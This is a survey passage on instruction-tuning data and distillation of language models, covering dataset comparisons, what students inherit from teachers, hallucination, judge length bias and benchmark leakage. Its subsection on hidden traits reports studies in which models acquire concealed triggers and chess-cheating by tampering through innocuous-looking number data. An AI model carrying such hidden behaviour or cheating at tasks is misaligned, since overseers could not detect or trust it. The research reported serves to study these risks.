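Newer general-purpose mixtures produce more similar scores. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing It in Post*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on each of three such mixtures and tested it on 14 benchmarks. The model averaged 51.4 with SmolTalk, 50.3 with Tülu 3's mixture and 47.7 with Orca-AgentInstruct, compared with 41.7 before this training. SmolTalk is mostly multi-turn conversation, while Tülu 3's mixture is mostly single questions and has more mathematics. Tülu 3 led by four points on HumanEval, and SmolTalk led on most of the other benchmarks.

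Djuhera and colleagues then tried to combine the best of both mixtures. They had a model rate samples of about 100,000 examples from each and kept the 80,000 or so with excellent instructions and highly rated responses. With Llama-3.1-8B, this selection beat the Tülu 3 sample overall but not the SmolTalk one, and it was clearly worse at programming. Filtering only for quality can change the mix of subjects and unintentionally cause the student to lose skills. For their final dataset, TuluTalk, they also considered task type. It is 14% smaller than Tülu 3's mixture, and models trained on it do as well or better on key benchmarks.

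### The same pattern on newer base models

*Closing the Data Loop* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared recent datasets, most of them with long reasoning traces. Each cell below gives the score for Qwen2.5-7B first and Qwen3-8B second, each averaged over four or five benchmarks. LIMO has only 817 mathematics examples, and MiroMind has 719,000. The two AM-Thinking sets are the mathematics and programming parts of one collection.

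| Training data | General | Mathematics | Programming | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4 / 58.7 | 39.8 / 51.2 | 50.1 / 52.4 | 42.7 / 50.6 |
| LIMO | 60.7 / 61.7 | 44.0 / 46.0 | 57.9 / 52.7 | 53.8 / 54.1 |
| MiroMind (mathematics) | 52.0 / 64.5 | 71.0 / 77.2 | 26.3 / 63.6 | 51.5 / 65.8 |
| AM-Thinking (mathematics) | 57.7 / 65.9 | 77.4 / 79.7 | 39.5 / 59.5 | 44.8 / 63.2 |
| AM-Thinking (programming) | 49.9 / 64.8 | 52.3 / 64.9 | 68.7 / 75.8 | 44.4 / 59.3 |
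| ODA-Mixture-500k | 63.4 / 71.2 | 72.8 / 77.2 | 66.7 / 73.0 | 59.6 / 69.7 |

Again, the datasets mostly raised scores in the subjects they covered. On Qwen2.5-7B, training on the two AM-Thinking sets gave scores that differed by 25 points in mathematics and 29 in programming. Some gains also transferred from programming to mathematics, where the programming set raised scores by more than 12 points on both base models.

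The side effects depended on the base model. Training on MiroMind's mathematics data cut Qwen2.5-7B's programming score almost in half but raised Qwen3-8B's by 11 points. Qwen2.5-7B may have lost some of its programming skill, or it may have begun to answer in a form the test software could not run.

A category average can hide opposite changes in the scores on individual benchmarks. Training Qwen3-8B on AM-Thinking's mathematics data raised its average score in the general category from 58.7 to 65.9. Most of the gain came from DROP, a reading test that often requires counting or arithmetic, where the score rose from 71.5 to 93.3. The model's score fell from 45.9 to 38.7 on IFEval, which checks whether a response follows instructions such as a minimum length.

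Gao and colleagues built ODA-Mixture-500k by combining LIMO with datasets that had ranked highly in mathematics, programming, general tasks or reasoning. It has the best overall average on both base models, and scores slightly below the specialised sets in mathematics and programming. OpenThoughts had found that adding sources lowered scores, but those sources all covered the same subject, so a weaker one added little new material. The mixture also had an advantage because Gao and colleagues chose its component datasets from a leaderboard that uses largely the same benchmarks as this comparison.

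### How much depends on the base model

Wang and colleagues trained four base models of about the same size on the same mixture of seven datasets. The average score was 22.2 for OPT 6.7B, 26.2 for Pythia 6.9B, 38.3 for LLaMA 7B and 45.7 for LLaMA-2 7B. OPT had been pretrained on 180 billion tokens and LLaMA-2 on 2 trillion. On MMLU, scores varied by 17 points between base models, but by only 8 points between the datasets they tried on LLaMA 13B, if Self-Instruct is left out. On AlpacaEval, scores varied more between datasets (67 points) than between base models (34 points).

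The newer results are similar in their overall averages. Nine of Gao and colleagues' datasets have results for both Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, and for eight of them the average was 7 to 18 points higher with Qwen3-8B. The public datasets in the comparison were at most 9 points apart on Qwen2.5-7B. Some of the gain with Qwen3-8B may come from how the models generated answers in the tests, since Qwen2.5-7B always chose its most probable token while Qwen3-8B sampled.

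Harada and colleagues compared 757 models by the probabilities they gave to the text of test questions. The fine-tuned models grouped almost perfectly by base model and only weakly by dataset. However, a model's predictions about such text come mostly from pretraining, and the fine-tuning sets had at most 20,000 examples. Two models can also be similar on this measure and still have quite different benchmark scores.

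In a single subject, a good dataset can make up for a weak base model. According to *OpenDataArena*, Llama-3.1-8B scored about 16 in mathematics before fine-tuning and Qwen2.5-7B about 40. After training on the AM-Thinking dataset, they scored 74.5 and 77.4. In programming, the gap shrank from 21 points to less than 5. Mathematics datasets have also become much better. Qwen2.5-7B scored around 35 in mathematics after training on datasets from 2023, lower than with no fine-tuning, and about 56 after training on datasets from the third quarter of 2025.

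A ranking of datasets made with one base model may not hold for another. *OpenDataArena* ranked 23 datasets on both Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.90 in mathematics, 0.28 in programming and -0.32 on general tasks. The paper attributes the negative correlation to Qwen3 having already learned most of what general instruction data teaches. Another possible explanation is the learning rate. The paper lists Qwen3 settings only for long traces, with a learning rate ten times the one used for short-answer datasets on Qwen2.5. A set of mathematics answers named after GPT-4o ranked 1st on general tasks with Qwen2.5 but 20th with Qwen3. If the team trained Qwen3 on it at the higher rate, that may have caused part of the drop.

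## What passes from teacher to student: style, skill, knowledge and hidden traits

The GPT4-Alpaca student won far more comparisons than the Alpaca student but scored only slightly higher on MMLU, so it had apparently learned GPT-4's style without much of its knowledge. Skill at mathematics and programming seems to pass more easily than facts, though researchers disagree about whether the student gains a new ability or makes better use of one it already had. A student can also acquire traits that nobody meant to pass on.

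### Imitating ChatGPT

In 2023, many people in the industry believed that cheap imitations would soon match the best closed models. Vicuna's developers, for example, estimated its quality at about 90% of ChatGPT's. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this belief by training GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion to imitate ChatGPT. The training sets ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens and drew on about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT responses from a public collection and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord.

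About 70 crowdworkers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which. They rated around 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The prompts excluded programming because crowdworkers could not judge it reliably. Adding more data soon stopped improving the ratings, but larger base models earned higher ones. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

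On tests with an answer key, however, the students did no better than their base models and sometimes did worse. These tests were MMLU, HumanEval and Natural Questions (factual questions on topics like those Wikipedia covers). More imitation data did not help, but a larger base model did.

The students had learned to copy ChatGPT's style very well. The table compares their answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. The last column compares two separate ChatGPT answers, which gives a rough upper limit on the similarity to expect.

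| Measure | Untuned LLaMA | Student, 20 million tokens | Student, 150 million tokens | ChatGPT answering again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | -0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

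In one published example, the student is asked how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning method. Its answer has the same layout as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the content is wrong. For instance, it describes REINFORCE as using a separate critic for each action, when the standard method has no critic. A crowdworker who doesn't know the subject could easily prefer such an answer.

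### The exception for narrow questions

Gudibande and colleagues also built a dataset for a single task. They gave ChatGPT five question-and-answer pairs at a time, drawn from ten Natural Questions examples, and asked for similar ones until they had 6,000. The table gives scores on Natural Questions.

| Base model | No imitation data | ChatGPT conversations | 6,000 narrow examples |
|---|---|---|---|
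| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so the 13B student closed about two-thirds of the gap. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that imitating one behaviour is far more feasible than imitating a whole model, which would need an enormous and much more varied dataset.

Some of this gain may come from answer format. Natural Questions counts an answer as correct only if it matches a reference exactly, so a full sentence that contains the reference gets no credit. The prompt for the 6,000 examples asked for answers of a few words, whereas ChatGPT's conversational answers are long. This difference could explain part of both the rise to 27 and the fall to 15, but the experiment does not separate the effects of format and knowledge.

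Scores on other benchmarks did improve in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, where LLaMA 13B gained 7 points on MMLU and 12.5 on GSM8K after training on ShareGPT conversations. The two groups prepared the data and trained their models differently, so the flat scores do not prove that training on ChatGPT's conversations cannot help. But even with the larger gains, the student remained well behind its teacher, despite the crowdworkers' ratings.

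### Style and stored knowledge

Gudibande and colleagues argue that a base model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining, which uses roughly 1,000 times more text than their imitation data. On this view, fine-tuning mainly teaches the model to use knowledge it already has. Zhou and others proposed a similar idea, the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, in 2023 after turning a base model into a competitive assistant with only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Under this hypothesis, a model acquires its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and later training teaches it which format to use with users.

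*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that supporters of the hypothesis have used different evidence. Some adapted a model with few examples, some changed few parameters, and some used prompts alone. Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps rising with much more fine-tuning. According to *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), studies of token probabilities found that fine-tuning mostly changes the probabilities of stylistic words.

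Misra and colleagues cite 2024 work by Raghavendra and others in which style stopped improving after about 100 examples, while reasoning continued to improve with more data. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, isolated the changes that affect only the final choice of each token. These changes accounted for much of the gain from alignment training, especially in safety, but not all of it. The strong form of the hypothesis, that fine-tuning teaches only style, is therefore probably wrong.

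### Can unfamiliar facts teach a model to guess?

If the student's knowledge barely changes, a knowledgeable teacher may do harm. Suppose a response names the founder of an obscure company, and nothing in the student's pretraining connects the two. Training still rewards the student for producing the name confidently. After many such examples, it may learn to answer confidently whether or not it has the right name stored. Gudibande and colleagues take this argument from earlier writers and suggest that developers may even want to avoid imitating better models.

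In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled test with Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked the base model each factual question 170 times, varying the prompts and sampling, and labelled a fact unknown if every answer was wrong. Then they fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

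The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on separate questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm. After 50 passes, when the model had learned every example, they did a lot. A simple formula fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

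Here $|D|$ is the size of the dataset, and the two $N$s count the known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. In a dataset with equal numbers of each, accuracy would reach 40.6% once the model had learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones. Learning the unknown ones as well would lower it to 36.4%. The measured drop in such a dataset was almost the same size, from 43.0% to 38.8%.

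The model also got worse at recalling facts that the base model had answered reliably. After training only on unknown facts, its accuracy on these reliably answered facts was 95.6% at the early stopping point but 55.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question absent from the training data, which Gekhman and colleagues take as a sign that the model had learned to answer without a basis in its knowledge. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) reports that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the responses given for unfamiliar examples in its training data.

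Gekhman and colleagues took a dataset in which half the questions had answers the model didn't already know, and replaced those answers with "I don't know". After training on it, the model answered 58.7% of test questions at the early stopping point and got 61.8% of those right. It answered about 36% of all questions correctly, compared with 43% after training on the original answers, but its share of wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%. Training past the early stopping point no longer lowered its accuracy on the questions it answered.

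Fine-tuning also taught more than style in this experiment, since the choice of examples affected how well the model could use facts it had already stored. The best training set consisted of facts that the base model recalled only some of the time. Training on it raised accuracy on similar facts to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on facts the model always recalled.

### Interference between similar facts

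Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, which is that new facts overwrite similar old ones. They taught models invented facts about entities with either realistic names, such as a city called "Bergadena", or random codes. As the number of new facts grew, those about realistic names caused more errors about real entities, such as Milan, while even a million facts about random codes caused almost none. If training on unknown facts simply taught models to guess, both kinds should have done similar harm.

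This is good evidence for interference, but the researchers count only errors on questions that the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning. A model might also learn to invent answers to questions it could never answer, and they would not count those errors. Interference may cause some errors and learned invention others.

The effect appears to be smaller in ordinary instruction data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 Alpaca examples and tested it on facts they had held back. Its accuracy ended 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below where it started. Training only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, reduced the 7.4-point drop to 0.9 points but lowered the AlpacaEval score by about 3 points. Penalizing the model for moving away from an earlier copy's predictions reduced the drop to 1.7 points without lowering the AlpacaEval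 score.

Removing unfamiliar claims from the responses can help too. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) did this with 3,468 human-written responses. They asked Qwen3-4B-Base five questions about each factual claim, sampled two answers to each question, and checked whether the answers supported the claim. A second model then rewrote the responses without the claims that the base model could not recall consistently. An older method instead removes claims to which the base model gives a low probability. After fine-tuning, the students wrote biographies of 500 people. The figures below for unsupported claims are calculated from the other figures.

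| Training responses | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
| Without low-probability claims | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Without claims the base model could not recall | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |

The last row has the highest share of supported claims partly because that student refused to write about half of the people, mostly those about whom the original student had made things up. The middle row is better evidence of the cause, because that student refused no more often than the original and made as many supported claims, but about a third fewer unsupported ones. Training on claims beyond the base model's knowledge therefore seems to make a student invent more. A strong teacher's responses probably contain many such claims, though Becker and colleagues did not test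 such responses.

### Do reasoning traces add ability?

Reasoning traces are the main counterexample to the view that students copy only style. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill and OpenThoughts students made large gains in mathematics and programming, where a confident tone does not raise scores. Unlike in factual recall, a student can derive an answer it has not stored. The newer base models were also far more capable than LLaMA. The gains could still come from abilities that the base model already had but rarely used.

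Researchers test this by giving the model many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ independent attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A base model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it within 256 attempts. As the number of attempts $k$ grows, the base model should therefore catch up with the fine-tuned model if fine-tuning only makes existing solutions more frequent, but a gap should remain if fine-tuning adds new ones.

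Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two models built on it, one trained by reinforcement learning and the other a distilled model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The reinforcement-learning model beat the base model when each had few attempts at a problem, but the base model overtook it when each had many. The distilled model stayed clearly ahead at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation, unlike the reinforcement learning they tested, gives a model new ways of reasoning. *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning* (2025) also reports much higher pass@k scores (the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts) after training on a teacher's traces.

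With so many attempts, a model may reach the right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the base model's solutions to the 25 GSM8K problems it solved less than 5% of the time. At least one solution was valid for 24 of them.

In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) investigated what the distilled models had gained. They distinguish *accuracy*, the average chance of success in one attempt, from *capability*, the share of problems a model can solve within many attempts. One can rise while the other falls. For example, a model that solves three problems with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.003 has an accuracy of 60%, while one with a probability of 0.5 on each has an accuracy of 50%. With 256 attempts, however, the first model solves 85% of the problems on average and the second solves nearly all of them.

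They compared the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and with a student they trained on traces from QwQ-32B. They used only traces for questions that the base model had solved at least once in 256 attempts. They reasoned that these traces could teach ways of reasoning but no new knowledge. The student's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but with many attempts the base model caught up. The student never solved seven of the 18 problems that the base model had solved one to four times in 256 attempts.

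R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, by contrast, solved 70.0% of the AIME 2025 problems within 256 attempts. The base model solved 56.7% and did no better with 512 attempts. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation extends a model's capability only if it brings in new knowledge.

The comparison doesn't support a conclusion that strong. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the gap is only four problems. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B also trained on about 800,000 examples, while the other student trained on at most 30,000, which came from a different teacher and covered easier questions. The extra capability could come from new facts, but also from harder problems, more practice or unfamiliar methods.

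### The case for elicitation

Yu and colleagues argue from their experiments with wrong traces and easy problems that students mainly learn to organise knowledge they already have. The gains also spread to other subjects. Training on mathematics traces raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench from 19.8% to 29.4%, or to 28.8% if the traces had wrong answers. New facts about programming cannot explain these gains, because the traces covered only mathematics.

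Their science results are less convincing. Before training, the same base model scored 16.2% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It must often have failed to give a usable answer, so some of its rise to 29.6% probably came from learning the answer format.

An experiment by Kim and colleagues supports elicitation as well. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the responses of a copy that had improved through reinforcement learning, without a stronger teacher. The base model's accuracy on new problems rose from 62.6% to 74.2%, almost matching the copy's 74.8%. Training the base model on its own correct responses raised accuracy only to 63.4%. The better responses came from a model with the same pretraining, so most of the gain must have been within the base model's reach.

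The two sides have largely measured different things. Yu and colleagues report average accuracy over single attempts, which can rise a great deal even if capability stays the same, so their results do not conflict with a wider gap at 256 attempts. Most likely, much of the gain on ordinary benchmarks comes from more reliable use of existing abilities, while training on large sets of hard traces also lets models solve some new problems. The distinction between reliability and new ability depends on the number of attempts, because someone who asks a question once gains little from an ability that shows up once in 256 tries.

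### Refusals and toxicity

A student can learn its teacher's safety behavior along with its style. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to avoid toxic text and decline some requests. Gudibande and colleagues found that their students became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's output, because they learned to decline in a similar way. The students' developers achieved this without collecting safety data of their own.

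Chen, Perin and colleagues found that safety depends heavily on shallow changes, which may explain why it passes so easily from teacher to student. They were also able to extract such changes from a small model and apply them to a larger one. But the student also inherits its teacher's biases and mistakes about what to refuse, and it may become more likely to refuse than its teacher, as the GPT4-Alpaca student perhaps did.

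### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In these cases, a reader could find the trait in the training data. In 2025, Cloud and others reported that a trait can also pass through data that seems to have nothing to do with it, which they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves, for example, cats.
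2. The teacher continues sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. Software discards any response that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. The student trains on the rest, without the system prompt.

The student then names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the general result with Qwen2.5-7B, though the effects differed somewhat in size. In the original experiments, the trait passed only if teacher and student came from the same base model. For instance, a preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. This suggests that the numbers don't contain information about cats that any model could learn. Instead, the prompt probably changes slightly which numbers the teacher picks, and a student with the same starting parameters can best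 reproduce those choices through parameter changes that also affect its answers about animals.

Skills can pass in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen3.6 model to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer 11,000 Alpaca instructions. They removed anything related to counting letters or spelling. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on these answers, and its counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%. A copy trained on the original model's own answers scored 26.6%. When they restricted both rounds of training to the attention layers, the student reached 59.8%.

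The same group passed on more worrying behaviour through sequences of numbers. One teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its student did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with male names. Another teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. In the main versions of both experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens, which contain more information than text. The letter-counting students saw only text, so their result is more relevant to published datasets.

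Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The addition's *rank* determines its size. Preferences passed from teacher to student at some ranks but faded at lower and higher ones, and they disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. The effect also depended on the wording of the system prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without it, close to the 8.9% before training. Llama 3.1 did not show the effect.

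Dubiński and colleagues also used only LoRA, so their stronger results do not show whether the effect survives full fine-tuning. The effect appeared reliably with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI does not disclose how that service works.

Many common pairings, such as DeepSeek-R1 with a Qwen student, do not share a base model and should be largely safe from this kind of transfer. The risk is greater when a developer trains a base model on responses from its own instruction-tuned version, which some students learn from most easily. Yu and colleagues, for example, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on traces from Qwen3-4B. Hidden transfer could in principle have contributed to that student's gains from wrong traces, but a Llama student, which has a different base, also improved.

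Filtering by topic cannot reliably stop such transfer, since the data contains nothing on the topic to remove. A shared base model also does not seem to be the only concern, since Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

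## How answer length, leaked test questions and chance distort comparisons

A model trained on one dataset can score higher than a model trained on another without being better. Judge models tend to rate long answers higher, training data may contain the test questions, and a gap of several points on a small test can be due to chance. Researchers can measure each of these effects and partly correct for it, but many comparisons still rely on a single run of each test.

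### Judges and long answers

Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between the AlpacaEval win rates of their LLaMA 13B students and the average number of different tokens in each student's answers. They doubt that GPT-4, the judge, was merely counting tokens. The correlation doesn't prove that length caused the wins, because better teachers often write longer responses.

But the teacher's quality can't explain the whole pattern. ChatGPT wrote the responses in the Baize dataset, and they averaged 53 tokens. The weaker text-davinci-003 wrote Alpaca's, which averaged 65. The students trained on these two datasets had the same win rate, 21.9%. People wrote the responses in both Dolly and Open Assistant. Dolly's averaged 91 tokens, and its student won 13.7% of comparisons. Open Assistant's averaged 213 tokens, and its student won 58.1%.

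In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of length by asking the same models for brief or detailed answers. GPT-4 Turbo is the baseline in AlpacaEval 2, so its default win rate is 50% by definition. That rate fell to 22.9% when the model was asked to be concise and rose to 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible. Some of this difference may be fair, because a brief answer can leave out something useful, but the model's knowledge and skill had not changed.

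### The length-controlled win rate

To correct for length, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. For model $m$ and instruction $x$, it predicts the probability of a win as

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\!\left(a_m + \phi_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + b_m \gamma_x\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $a_m$ is the model's general quality relative to the baseline, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction. $\Delta$ is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficients $\phi_m$ and $b_m$ set how strongly length and difficulty affect the model's results. The tanh function flattens out, so extra length matters less once an answer is much longer than the baseline's.

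The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction over all 805 instructions with the length term set to zero. Suppose that for one instruction the quality term is -0.3, the difficulty term is -0.1 and $\phi_m$ is 1. If the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is tanh(1), or 0.76. The total is 0.36, which gives a 59% chance of winning. Without the length term the total is -0.4 and the chance is 40%.

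The table shows models' win rates, in percent, when they were asked for brief answers, given no instruction about length, or asked for detailed answers.

| Model | Ordinary win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 / 50.0 / 64.3 | 41.9 / 50.0 / 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 / 18.3 / 24.6 | 23.0 / 23.7 / 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 15.7 / 24.4 | 18.2 / 25.3 / 30.3 |
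| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 / 2.6 / 2.9 | 4.5 / 5.9 / 6.8 |

The correction works almost perfectly for Mixtral, but Claude 2.1 still gains 12 points by giving detailed answers instead of brief ones, compared with 15 points without it. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) also moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% by changing only the length it asked for.

A developer can also exploit the length correction. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where they were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to the answers' short length, and the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalising large values of $\phi_m$ reduced it to 12.2%.

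Overall, the adjusted scores agree better with people's preferences. Across 38 models, their rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between anonymous models, was 0.98, compared with 0.94 for the ordinary win rate. But users can prefer a well-presented wrong answer, as the crowdworkers did when they rated imitations of ChatGPT.

### Tone, formatting and the judge's own style

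The regression has no terms for lists, a confident tone or similarity to the judge's own writing, so it does not correct for them. Dubois and colleagues note that researchers could add such terms. They also tried three judges. Mistral Large gave its own answers a win rate of 45.5% against GPT-4 Turbo, while GPT-4 Turbo gave those answers 32.7% and Claude 3 Opus gave them 28.2%. Self-preference does not explain the whole gap, since Mistral Large also gave GPT-3.5 and an older GPT-4 higher win rates than the other two judges did. All three judges ranked the models in the same order.

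When the judge is also the teacher, as with GPT4-Alpaca on AlpacaEval, adjusting for length doesn't remove any advantage the student gets from writing like the judge.

The choice of adjustment still affects rankings in 2026, even when people judge the answers. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports the ratings of NVIDIA's models on the Arena's text leaderboard. Without adjustment, the older Nemotron 3 Ultra leads Nemotron 3.5 Super by 32 points, equivalent to winning about 55% of direct comparisons. Controlling for style cuts the lead to 6 points, less than the margin of error. In a version that accounts for factuality, Super leads by 55 points, though its ratings are preliminary. In NVIDIA's own chat benchmark, a judge model sees each pair of answers in both orders, and the scoring adjusts for length.

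### How test questions enter a dataset

*K2-Horizon* (2026), on a family of open models, lists several ways test questions get into training data: web pages quote them, developers build synthetic data from benchmark problems, and public datasets sometimes include a benchmark's test set. A teacher model's own training data may also include the questions. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) cites OpenAI's report that GPT-4's training data contained 25% of HumanEval. If a developer asks such a model for new programming exercises, it could return reworded versions of some of those problems.

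Yang and colleagues found this kind of overlap in Code-Alpaca, a programming dataset that text-davinci-003 wrote using the Self-Instruct method. For each HumanEval problem, they retrieved the most similar training example and asked GPT-4 whether the two were the same problem. GPT-4 identified rewordings of 21 of the 164 problems (12.8%), including one that asks for a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to n. That exercise is so common that text-davinci-003 could have written it without being trained on HumanEval, but a student model trained on Code-Alpaca is still trained on a test question.

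Even with this help, Wang and colleagues' Code-Alpaca student scored slightly lower on HumanEval than their GPT4-Alpaca student. GPT4-Alpaca's real advantage may therefore be larger than the scores show, unless its data contains leaked test questions too. Leaks also occur in mathematics data. MathInstruct, which is built partly from the MATH benchmark's training questions, contains rewordings of 769 of the benchmark's 5,000 test questions.

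### Why filters miss paraphrases

*Decontamination* means removing training examples that match or closely resemble test questions. The usual method is to search for *n-grams*, runs of $n$ consecutive words or tokens, that appear in both. OpenAI used runs of 13 for GPT-3, and *K2-Horizon* uses runs of 8 tokens.

Checks that look for shared runs of words can easily miss a paraphrased test question. One MATH test question is "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?", and the benchmark's training set contains "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?" The two questions are equivalent, but the longest run of words they share is "How many".

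Guha and colleagues added a second check to their 13-gram filter for OpenThoughts. They divide the length of the longest common subsequence of characters by the length of the longer text, and discard the example if the result is at least 75%. For the two MATH questions, the result is 36/59, or 61%, so this pair would pass both checks. The filter caught all but 12 of 3,092 planted test questions, while discarding 1.4% of clean questions. But the planted questions were exact copies or had only small changes, such as a few synonyms or different paragraph breaks.

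Comparing *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, catches more paraphrases, but no single similarity threshold works for every subject. Yang and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.8 suits abstract algebra but misses paraphrased sociology questions, while 0.4 flags many unrelated algebra questions. They therefore use embeddings only to find candidate pairs, which a strong model then judges. On paraphrased MMLU questions, this method scored between 0.94 and 0.97, compared with 0 for matching 10-grams, on a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and where 1 is perfect.

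NVIDIA now uses a similar method for Nemotron 3.5. It removed 20,671 examples, about 0.09% of the data, but these matched 6.0% of the questions in 30 benchmarks. Many test questions can therefore leak even when the contamination rate is very low, such as the 0.026% of documents that *K2-Horizon* gives for its reasoning data. In tests with deliberately altered questions, NVIDIA's judge caught 87.5% of those from a benchmark of computer tasks and 79.1% of those from GPQA Diamond.

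### How much a leak raises scores

In an extreme case, Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B on paraphrases of the GSM8K test questions, and its score rose from 28.7% to 95.3%. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) mixed 10,000 clean OpenThoughts 3 examples with three copies of six whole benchmarks. A student trained on this mixture averaged 53.3%, while one trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5%. On AIME 2025, the leaked questions raised the score from 21.7% to 40.0%. Training on all 1.2 million clean examples, 80 times as many, raised the average to 61.2%. Fewer than 4,000 leaked examples therefore produced more than half of that gain.

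Training on leaked test questions can also raise scores on questions that did not leak. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with four reworked versions of each question in half of the test. After ten passes through the data, three student models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the half that had not leaked than copies trained on clean data. For one of them, Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the clean copy got worse.

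Spiesberger and colleagues also searched Olmo 3's public training data, which its developers had filtered. They found equivalents of every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and of 76% of the problems in a CodeForces test set. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the matches.

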